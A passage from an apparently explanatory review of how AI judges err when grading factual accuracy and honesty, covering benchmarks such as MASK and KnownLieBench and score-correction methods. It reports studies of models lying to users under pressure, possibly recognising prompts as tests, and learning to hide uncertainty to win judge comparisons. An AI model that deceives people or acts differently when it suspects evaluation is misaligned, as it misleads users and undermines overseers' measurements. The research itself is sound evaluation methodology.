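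When the reference was false, GPT-4o rejected nearly every answer, as if an answer had to match both the reference and its own belief. It therefore scored about 50%. A judge that relied only on its own belief would have scored 0%, because it would accept the true answer and reject the swapped one, getting both of the last two pairings wrong. Qwen3-4B with reasoning made the opposite error, usually accepting an answer that matched either the reference or its own belief. Its accuracy with swapped references was 58.3%, not far from GPT-4o's, but its errors would make the judged models look better, while GPT-4o's would make them look worse.

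### Are the judge's beliefs responsible?

Lee and colleagues tested whether judges do badly simply because a swapped reference makes the task confusing. They asked each judge the questions directly, picked out those where its answer differed from the original reference, and used that answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the accuracy gap nearly vanished, so the judges could follow a swapped reference when they agreed with it.

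This control is less decisive than it looks, because the original reference now conflicts with the judge's answer. If judges overrode the reference in every conflict, they should have done worse with the original references, reversing the gap, but the gap was close to zero. One explanation is that a judge's wrong answers are often guesses, which it drops when given the real answer. The judge's own answers also fit the question better than random names do. Plausible swaps share this advantage, and on NQ-Open they produced gaps of only 1 to 6 points for 11 of the 13 judges. For those 11, plausibility could explain much of the difference between the control and the random swaps. Belief seems to matter more for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose gaps with plausible swaps were 13.0 and 11.0 points.

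Two other results fit the idea that judges resist a reference when they hold a strong belief. The gap was larger when the false reference was a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was an obscure one. It was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. Familiar statements mislead language models in a similar way in natural language inference (NLI).

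### Do more capable judges do better?

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not solve the problem, which they describe as a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their results support this conclusion for model size but not for capability in general. The last two columns below show the gaps they report, averaged over all four datasets.

| Judge | SciQ accuracy, original references | SciQ accuracy, random swaps | Average gap, random swaps (points) | Average gap, plausible swaps (points) |
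|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 26.5 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 33.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 26.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 25.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 17.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 29.9 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 6.7 | 1.4 |
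| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Making a judge ten times larger did not help in the Qwen2.5 family. But the three judges trained to reason before answering had average gaps of 2.0 to 17.1 points with random swaps, compared with 25.8 to 36.5 for the other ten. Among the reasoning judges, the larger Qwen3 model did much better than the smaller one. Three judges are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern is strong evidence against the claim that the problem affects all current judges to a similar degree.

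Asking an older model to write out its reasoning does not have the same effect. With GPT-4o, it widened the gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random swaps but narrowed it from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. The researchers read 50 cases in which the added reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and GPT-4o had overridden the reference in all of them. In one, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o said this was wrong, gave Shere Khan as the correct answer and rejected an answer that matched the reference.

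Directly telling the judge to use only the reference helped in all eight combinations of dataset and swap type, but not enough to close the gap. On SciQ, the gap was still 34.1 points with random swaps and 20.2 points with plausible ones.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, warn that the problem could be worse in newer models. They gave six models passages that contradicted what the models believed. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage contradicted its knowledge in an implausible way than if the passage agreed with it. This was the largest drop among the six models, and it suggests that a recent model can fall back on its beliefs.

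The other result they cite shows GPT-5.2 relying too much on the text, the opposite of the error that makes a judge override a reference. When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, its score fell from 89.2% to 33.7% if the passage contained a plausible contradiction. Sun and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge. GPT-5's small gaps are more direct evidence about reference-based grading, but neither study tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the current judge for AA-Omniscience.

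### Wrong and outdated references

Real reference answers are sometimes wrong. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, for example because reputable sources disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. Such errors are more like plausible swaps than random swaps, so the smaller gaps in the last column of the table better reflect what to expect on ordinary benchmarks.

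A few wrong references can matter a lot when scoring a good model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals. In early December 2026, the highest accuracy on the benchmark was 79%, for Claude Fable 5.2, and the lowest hallucination rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon.

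Suppose a model answers 790 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines the other 202. Its hallucination rate is 8/210, or 3.8%. If the references for ten of its correct answers are wrong, a judge that follows them will report 18 wrong answers out of 220, or 8.2%. The errors lower the model's measured accuracy by only one percentage point but more than double its measured hallucination rate.

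A judge that overrode those ten references would give the true figures. But the score would then measure agreement with the judge on some questions and with the reference on others, although the benchmark is presented as measuring agreement with the references. Readers could not tell which questions were which. The score would also favour models that share the judge's beliefs, including its false ones.

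Overriding the reference answer would usually be a bad policy on questions this hard. GPT-4.1, the judge for SimpleQA Verified, also took the test. By its own grading, it answered 39.8% of the questions correctly and got nearly all the others wrong. If only a few percent of the references are faulty, the reference is almost always right when GPT-4.1 disagrees with it. GPT-4.1 is probably not confident enough in many of its wrong answers to override the reference, but a confident mistake could lead it to reject a correct answer.

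An outdated reference may not conflict with the judge's beliefs, because the judge may have learned the same outdated fact. It will then confidently reject an up-to-date answer. If researchers update the reference but keep the old judge, the judge may still reject the up-to-date answer because it doesn't match what the judge learned. The smaller gaps for fast-changing facts suggest that this happens less often than the SciQ results might imply.

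It is safer to resolve doubts about a reference answer before grading. Haas and colleagues used models with web search to look for conflicting sources, then corrected what they could and dropped 145 of 1,218 questions that were ambiguous or had sources they could not reconcile. That is 12%, well above the 3% that Wei and colleagues estimated for the full set. The two checks used different standards, but the gap may also be partly because Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. A question with a wrong reference looks difficult because correct answers are marked wrong, so any benchmark that keeps only its hardest questions risks collecting bad references.

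### False sources and unsupported truths

The same conflict can arise when a judge checks whether a text is faithful to its source. A judge that relies on its own knowledge might fail a summary that repeats an article's wrong date and pass one that corrects it. Lee and colleagues tested only question answering and caution that their results may not carry over to summaries. Ramprasad and Wallace did test summaries and found that GPT-4o-mini tended to rely on its own knowledge.

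Sun and colleagues give an example in which a model answered a question based on a passage claiming that people can treat a toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible without a dentist, and the reference answer was "Yes". The model repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o marked its answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. GPT-4o's task was to compare the answer with the reference, though the danger would be a good reason to fail it in a safety test. Over 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. Some of the disagreements occurred because GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge, but the researchers did not report how many.

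Fiction could cause similar errors, depending on what it changes. A judge has no prior beliefs about an invented character, so a story about one should be fairly easy to check. A story in which Elizabeth II wins a goalkeeping award would probably be harder, because the judge has strong beliefs about the real person.

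## How do judge errors change the results of honesty tests?

An honesty test compares each model's statements with its own beliefs instead of a shared answer key, so researchers first have to ask the model what it believes. A judge then reads both those replies and the statement being tested, and it can misread either.

### How MASK labels a lie

MASK, the honesty benchmark of Ren and colleagues, has 1,500 items. Each is built around a proposition with one part left open, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

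1. **Pressure.** A prompt written by a person gives the model a reason to say something false. It might ask for a press statement on behalf of someone who would benefit from a low poverty figure.
2. **Belief.** In separate conversations without that pressure, the model answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two questions about related details.
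3. **Extraction.** A judge reads each reply and records the position it takes, if any. "Some people say" counts as no position, while "all scientific evidence indicates" counts as a clear one.
4. **Comparison.** A program compares the recorded positions. If the neutral answers conflict, the model has no belief on the matter. If the pressured reply takes no position, it is an evasion. If the pressured reply contradicts a stable belief, it is a lie.

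The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasions and missing beliefs do not lower it. One of the six scenario types has no belief questions because the prompt supplies the facts that the model is pressured to deny.

Ren and colleagues decided against having a judge compare replies directly, partly because its verdicts were hard to interpret. Having the judge extract the answer from each reply leaves a record that a person can check. The judge also doesn't need the correct answer, such as the true poverty rate, so its own beliefs should affect the result less.

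*Just Ask Jev* (2026) challenges this choice. Its judge, Jev, saw a model's answers to five belief questions and the statement it made under pressure, then gave a single score for deception. Jev had an F1 score of 0.978 on MASK's factual items, compared with 0.780 for the researchers' own version of the MASK pipeline. They attribute the pipeline's lower score to small errors that added up over its steps. However, the reference labels appear to come from another model judge, so the result may not show which method is closer to human judgement. The replies all came from one small model, Gemma-2-2B.

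On one type of item, 11 of Jev's 13 remaining false alarms were disagreements with the reference judge about what counts as a lie. For example, a model had continued a user's draft claiming that George Washington Carver was best known for inventing peanut butter. Jev counted this as asserting the claim, while the reference judge recorded no commitment.

### What 86.4% agreement can show

Ren and colleagues checked the pipeline by labelling every judging step by hand for 150 examples and working out the final result from those labels. Their result matched the automatic one 86.4% of the time.

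This is lower than it would be for a single reading, because a yes-or-no item requires the judge to read six replies. If the judge read each reply correctly 97.6% of the time, and any mistake spoiled the result, it would get 86.4% of the items right (0.976⁶). In practice, the effect of a mistake depends on which reply the judge misreads. Misreading a neutral answer will usually make the model's belief look inconsistent, which can hide a lie but can't make an honest reply look like one, while misreading the pressured reply can do either.

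The agreement rate also has a sampling error because it comes from 150 examples. Its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.864 × 0.136 / 150), or about 5.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 81% and 92%.

A larger sample would narrow that range but still wouldn't show whether the errors fall evenly on all the models. Suppose two models each lie on 30% of items, and the judge is right 86.4% of the time for both. If all its mistakes are missed lies on the first model and false alarms on the second, it will report lying rates of 16.4% and 43.6%. This is an extreme case, but the published agreement figure does not rule it out. The sample has roughly five examples from each of about 30 models, far too few to estimate the judge's error rates on any one model. Without those error rates, researchers can't correct the reported lying rates.

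When a judge mistakes evasions for lies, it inflates the lying rates of evasive models the most. In the original results from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of items and Llama 3.1 405B on 28.0%. Claude was openly honest on 47.6% and Llama on only 21.6%, so evasions and missing beliefs made up about 26% of Claude's results and 50% of Llama's. If the judge mistook one in ten of these for lies, Llama's lying rate would rise by about 5 points and Claude's by about 2.6. The difference between those increases is larger than the 1.4-point gap between the two models' reported lying rates.

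Ren and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts a model as lying on an item if it lies in any of ten attempts. GPT-4o's lying rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0% by this measure. Judge errors may account for some of the increase. If the judge mislabeled 2% of honest replies as lies, and these errors were independent, it would label at least one reply a lie in 18% of items on which the model was honest all ten times.

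*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 mini as the judge for MASK to save money and time. Its scores may therefore differ from the original MASK scores partly because of the change in judge.

### When a contradiction is not a lie

Even a judge that reads every reply correctly can mislabel a reply as a lie, because a model may contradict its earlier answer without lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give an example from MASK in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and professional calm in stage directions, then assured the president that the documents were safe. MASK would count this as a lie, but Gemini seems to have treated the prompt as fiction.

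Ren and colleagues tried to avoid obvious role-play in the MASK prompts, but several Google models judged most types of these prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would probably write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would. The question may have led to that answer, so the answer does not prove that Gemini had identified the prompts as a test while responding to them.

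A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. A simple instruction to stop role-playing almost always made models drop MASK's personas. They conclude that Gemini may have come to believe it was Qwen, in which case saying so was honest. They note that the AI company xAI uses MASK in its risk management framework, so this matters beyond research.

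Chance can produce contradictions too. If a model gives its usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, whether or not it is under pressure, one neutral answer and one answer under pressure will conflict 18% of the time. Requiring three matching neutral answers first, as MASK does, reduces the conflicts to about 7% of items, and the related questions should reduce them further.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They first labelled them using simple rules, such as whether a model changed its answer after a user hinted at another one. They then had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, and it changed about 25% of them. For one kind of flattery test, it changed 46%. Many of the answers that the rules labelled as lies had probably changed at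 random.

GPT-5's labels often came closer to the researchers' reading of some random samples, but the researchers give no agreement rate and say they find it hard to trust even their best labels. The detectors they trained averaged an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie and 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. The researchers suggest that wrong labels may partly explain the gap, since a detector could have learned to spot a change of role or an agreeable answer instead of a lie.

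Training a model to lie does not guarantee that its false statements are correctly labeled as lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found that many models trained this way do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Some may have learned the false statement as a fact. The researchers therefore built 13 test models whose hidden beliefs they could check in the models' written reasoning.

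### Does a model lose credit for admitting doubt?

An honest model should say when it is unsure, but a judge may penalize it for saying so. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested for this bias with a benchmark called EMBER. The researchers took 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot that people had graded as right or wrong. They added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" without otherwise changing the answers, then had five judges grade both versions against a reference answer.

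Adding doubt to correct answers lowered GPT-4o's judging accuracy by 19.0 points on GPT-4's answers and 6.6 points on Bing's. It also made GPT-4o better at rejecting wrong answers, so GPT-4o was stricter overall. Combining the two effects gives the accuracy GPT-4 would have scored under each judge. Its true accuracy on these questions was 84.4%.

| Judge | Reported accuracy, plain answers | Reported accuracy, same answers with doubt |
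|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.5% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 85.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 74.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 64.0% |

The added doubt hardly affected people. In a smaller test with 100 answers, their accuracy was 87.3% without it and 87.0% with it. Some of the phrases, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", sound like the start of a refusal, which may have misled the judges.

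A judge's bias against expressions of doubt can reverse a comparison between models. As a judge, Llama-3-70B preferred a stronger GPT model's answers to a weaker one's 58.6% of the time. After researchers added expressions of doubt to the stronger model's answers, this fell to 22.8%. Training a model to win such comparisons would teach it to hide its uncertainty.

On MASK, a reply that takes no clear position counts as an evasion, which does not lower the honesty score. A model that started to hedge more could therefore appear more honest on MASK and less accurate on another test, even though its beliefs had not changed.

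It is unclear whether judges from 2025 and 2026 still penalize doubt. Larger models were generally less affected in EMBER, which gives some reason to expect improvement. But GPT-4o did much worse than the older GPT-4-turbo when grading single answers, so newer judges need to be tested separately.

### How much deception rates depend on the judge

The most direct way to measure a judge's influence is to have other judges grade the same conversations. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) did this for KnownLieBench, a test in which a model plays a customer service agent. The agent first answers a neutral question to show that it knows what the customer is owed, such as a refund to their card. It then talks to a simulated customer. In one condition, it has a private business reason to deny the refund, and in another, it has instructions to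 lie.

GPT-5.1 judges whether the agent made a false claim, and must quote the claim. A program counts it as a lie only if the quotation matches something the agent wrote. This keeps invented statements out of the count, though GPT-5.1 can still misjudge a real one.

Two people labelled 60 conversations, in two sets of 30, to test five possible judges. The four judges other than GPT-5.1 then re-graded conversations from three open models. The last two columns show how far each judge's deception rates differed from GPT-5.1's across 18 combinations of model, instructions and customer trust.

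| Judge | Kappa with people, first set | Kappa with people, second set | Average difference (points) | Largest difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 6.8 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 1.00 | 3.4 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.60 | 0.97 | 6.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.58 | 0.86 | 4.6 | 14.6 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed most with people, yet the deception rates it reported differed most from GPT-5.1's on average. This was partly because the program could not read some of Haiku's output and recorded those cases as honest. Leaving them out reduced the average difference to 5.4 points. Gemini's rise from 0.64 to a perfect 1.00 also suggests that 30 conversations are too few to separate good judges from mediocre ones.

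The study's main comparisons held under every judge. For example, models lied more when told to, and a trusting customer caught fewer lies. But these effects are large. Across all 18 models in the benchmark, deception rose from about 25% with only a business incentive to 69% with instructions to lie, so a shift of a few points could hardly reverse the result. The re-grading did not test whether the ranking of models would stay the same. With a distrustful customer and no instruction to lie, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a deception rate of 53.1% and Llama-3.1-8B had 50.0%. A different judge could easily reverse that order if it shifted the two models' rates by different amounts.

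KnownLieBench also includes conversations in which the agent has no reason to lie. For each of the 16 models with published results, GPT-5.1 labeled at most 2.1% of these conversations as deceptive. This suggests it rarely mistakes ordinary customer service for lying, although conversations in which the agent is under pressure probably contain more borderline claims.

The definition of a lie can matter as much as the judge. When the agent had not been told to lie, it still mentioned the refund or other remedy to the customer in about a third of the conversations counted as deceptive. It might have lied about a fee or a deadline instead, which the neutral question does not cover. Not counting these conversations as deceptive lowered the rate from 21.9% to 14.7%.

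In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) use a much broader definition. In their game, one of four players knows which room is deadly, and staying silent about it can count as deception. They classified 73% of 392 games as deceptive, but put only one game in the category for false statements about a room's safety or the player's own knowledge. Most of the other deceptive games involved suggesting the deadly room to someone or keeping quiet. Three judges labelled the messages, and their labels led to the same category in 346 games. In a sample of 24 games, human annotators agreed with the final category 85% of the time. Because the definition is broader, the 73% would not be comparable with a lying rate from MASK even if the judges made no errors.

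### Four judges, one set of instructions

Judges can disagree about what is deceptive even when they have detailed instructions. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 Nano to judge, from a model's reasoning as well as its answer, whether the model was trying to mislead someone. The judge's instructions list ten innocent explanations to rule out first, including honest mistakes and open fiction.

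When the judge called a response deceptive, the majority of human annotators agreed 94.4% of the time (precision). It caught 88.9% of the responses that the majority called deceptive (recall). These figures exclude responses that people labelled unclear, which were probably among the hardest to judge.

The judge's high precision depends partly on how common deception was in the sample. The published figures imply that people labeled about 68% of the responses deceptive, and that the judge wrongly flagged 11.4% of the rest. If only 10% of responses were deceptive and the judge's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 19% of all responses, and more than half of those flags would be wrong.

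However, the judge's error rates clearly vary with the material, so the rates from one sample are an unreliable guide to those on another. On a set of ethical dilemmas where nobody had asked the models to lie, the judge flagged at most 1% of responses, so its false alarm rate there must have been far below 11.4%.

Asad and colleagues also gave the same instructions and 600 responses to three other judges. Agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.39, between GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to 0.80, between GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Working backwards from the published agreement figures shows how many responses each judge called deceptive:

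| Judge | Share of the 600 responses called deceptive |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | about 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 25% |

The researchers chose the sample so that GPT-5 Nano had flagged half of it, so these are not typical deception rates. But Gemini flagged deception half as often as GPT-5 Nano in the same responses. Gemini may be too lenient, or the other three judges too harsh. Agreement among those three doesn't show which is true, since they may share the same mistakes.

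### Can a model's own account confirm the label?

Researchers sometimes check a judge's labels by asking the tested model whether it lied. Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, using a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure to lie. Excluding evasions, GPT-4o's admissions and denials matched MASK's labels 83.6% of the time. This is useful evidence that the benchmark detects something real, but the model may still be playing its role when it answers the follow-up, or may admit to a lie because the question suggests one.

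Contreras's study of 25 models gives another reason for caution. The models answered a questionnaire about their own behaviour, then 151 people and a panel of three model judges rated samples of the models' writing. For responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with a request, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The judges did not rate models from their own companies, and controlling for length, formatting and enthusiasm did not remove the correlation with the judges' ratings.

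If the same happened with honesty, a model's self-report and a judge's verdict could agree while both differed from what people would say. One possible cause is that developers train many models towards a similar idea of a good assistant, which could affect both how models describe themselves and how they judge others.

The finding is only suggestive. Of the five traits, only responsiveness showed a clear link between self-descriptions and judges' ratings, and the difference between judges and people had a p-value of 0.042. A simple correction for testing five traits would raise that to 0.21. Judges and people also agreed fairly well on responsiveness, with a correlation of 0.59. In addition, the questionnaire did not measure honesty.

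## Can a biased judge's scores be corrected?

Researchers can try to correct a biased judge by changing how it reaches its verdicts, for example with a better prompt, or by adjusting its scores afterwards. To adjust the scores, they measure the judge's error rates on a calibration set (answers that people have also labelled) and use those rates to estimate the true score. This can work well for a single model if the labelled answers come from that model. If they come from a different model, the adjustment can make a comparison between models less accurate than it would be with no correction.

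### Better prompts

Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges. The method that did best on MT-Bench combines several fixes. The judge scores both answers on five criteria, reasons step by step and compares the answers in both orders. If the verdict flips, it counts as a tie. The table shows how often each judge matched the right label on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar, where the worse answer is designed to look appealing.

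| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined method | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, combined method | LLMBar, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% | 83.5% |

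On MT-Bench, the combined method improved three judges' results by 4.5 to 11.5 points and made no clear difference to the other two. On LLMBar, it lowered Llama's result by 13 points. One answer in each LLMBar pair is clearly better, so every tie is a mistake.

Judging truth resembles LLMBar in that there is usually a right verdict. Reasoning alone therefore seems safer, but both benchmarks test whether a judge can pick the better answer, so how much it would improve judgments of truthfulness is unknown. Reasoning can also make those judgments worse, as it did when GPT-4o graded against obviously wrong references.

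Prompts also left much of the bias in place. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (always choosing formatted text over plain prose), reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49. No method reduced verbosity bias in all the judges.

### A minority veto

Some AI judges accept nearly every answer they assess. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece was valid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, because it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't there. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but identified less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

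The researchers wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The worst estimate by a single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points. With a majority vote, the largest error was 14.8 points. It fell to 4.8 after the researchers repaired verdicts that their software had failed to read. A minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid, reduced the largest error to 2.8 points.

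The veto is much better at estimating the overall share of valid feedback than at identifying invalid items. It accepted 95.5% of valid items but caught only 30.9% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 items, 75 would be invalid, and the veto would wrongly accept about 52 of those and wrongly reject about 42 valid items. These errors nearly cancel out, so the estimate would be 93.5% valid when the true figure is 92.5%, even though almost two-thirds of the rejected items would be valid.

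That balance depends on how common invalid feedback is. If 30% of a model's feedback were invalid and the veto's error rates stayed the same, the veto would report 88% of the feedback as valid, when the true figure is 70%. The threshold of four also came from the human labels, so this method needs labels too. More than a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all 14 judges, so no voting threshold could catch them without rejecting everything.

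### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Medical researchers have long had a similar problem with screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for recovering the true rate of a disease from the share of positive tests. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges in their work on reporting judges' scores.

Suppose a judge looks for lies. Sensitivity is now the share of lies it flags, and specificity is the share of honest replies it clears. With θ as the true lying rate and p as the reported rate, the earlier formula for a judge's reported score becomes:

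p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives:

p = (1 − specificity) + θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this invented example, a judge reports the same lying rate for two models but raises more false alarms about model A:

| | Model A | Model B |
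|---|---|---|
| Reported lying rate | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Correction | 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.85 |
| True lying rate | 20% | 29% |

Of A's 1,000 replies, 200 are lies. The judge flags 180 of them and 120 of the 800 honest replies, for a total of 300 flags. Of B's 1,000 replies, about 294 are lies. The judge flags 265 of them and 35 honest replies, which also totals 300. Even if A never lied, the judge would report a lying rate of 15%.

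### Why a weak judge makes the correction unstable

The bottom of the fraction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags lies and honest replies at the same rate. When J is 0, the judge's verdicts contain no information about the lying rate.

An error in the reported rate grows by a factor of 1/J in the corrected rate. With a J of 0.75, a one-point error becomes 1.3 points. With a J of 0.1, it becomes 10 points. Errors in the measured sensitivity and specificity grow in the same way, and researchers can only estimate these from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

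variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of replies the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of honest replies and lies that people have labelled. Having the judge grade more replies shrinks only the first term, because the other two depend on how many replies people label.

Suppose people label 200 random replies from each model, and the judge grades a very large number. The corrected lying rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 6.4 points for A and 4.0 for B. The gap between them would be 9.4 points, give or take 7.5. These 400 labels would be just enough to show that B lies more, but too few to estimate the difference precisely. The check on MASK, with about five labelled examples per model, is far too small for this.

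The margin of error depends on which replies people label. For model A, labelling 100 lies and 100 honest replies would widen it to 7.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms, which occur only on honest replies. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

### Why two models may need separate calibration sets

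The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the test contains a different mix of lies and honest replies from the calibration set, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Those rates can differ between models, so measuring them once and using them for every model can produce wrong corrections. In the example, pooling equal numbers of honest replies from A and B would give a specificity of 0.90 and a corrected lying rate of 25% for both models, even though their real rates differ.

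With a shared calibration set, the correction can never reverse a ranking. Both models have the same specificity and the same J in the formula, so subtracting one corrected rate from the other leaves:

corrected difference = reported difference / J

If the judge has the same error rates for both models, this correction restores the gap between their scores that the judge's errors had shrunk. If the error rates differ and the raw scores put the wrong model ahead, the correction increases that model's lead.

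*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this with simulated judges and models. One model was 5 points more accurate than the other, and the judge's J for the weaker model was 0.3. The shared correction worked when the judge's J for the stronger model was also 0.3, but it became more biased as the two values moved apart. When they differed by 0.3, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true value less often.

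Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last row uses an improved form of prediction-powered inference, which the next part describes.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
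| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration set | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate sets | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate sets | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

Gemma was ahead in biology, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that to 33 points. The correction divided the raw difference by 0.382, the judge's J for Qwen's answers. For Gemma's answers, J was only 0.094, with an interval that included zero. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also wrongly put Gemma behind, by 11.5 points before correction and 21.8 after. These judges were deciding which answers were correct, so the result bears directly on truthfulness scores.

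Separate calibration sets removed the false confidence but left an interval more than 100 points wide. J was near zero, so the judge's verdicts on Gemma's biology answers contained almost no useful information, and no formula can add the missing information.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. In biology that difference was large and clearly not zero, a clear sign that the models should not share a correction. In mathematics the difference could have been zero, yet the shared correction still turned a near-tie into an 8.9-point lead for Qwen. Even a difference of zero doesn't make a shared correction safe. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 for one model, and 0.80 and 0.95 for another. J is 0.75 for both, but if both have a reported lying rate of 30%, their true rates are 20% and 33%.

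Sharing a correction across models can work when the judge treats them alike. Jain and colleagues used the same equation for all 14 judges and 14 models, and searched for the accuracies and error rates that best explained the share of each model's feedback that each judge had accepted. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's feedback reduced it to about the level of the best veto, and labels for five models reduced the average error on the sixth to 1.2 points. The researchers estimate that adding labels for five models took 200 hours.

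Their method assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model. The veto results suggest this is only roughly true. GPT-4 had the highest share of invalid feedback, at 13.5%. If the veto had caught 30.9% of GPT-4's invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of its valid feedback, the estimate for GPT-4 would have been off by more than 5 points. The veto's largest error for any model was only 2.8 points, so the 14 judges must have been stricter with GPT-4's feedback than with other models' feedback.

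### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. The judge grades a large number of replies, people label a small random sample from the same model, and researchers add the average disagreement to the judge's score:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

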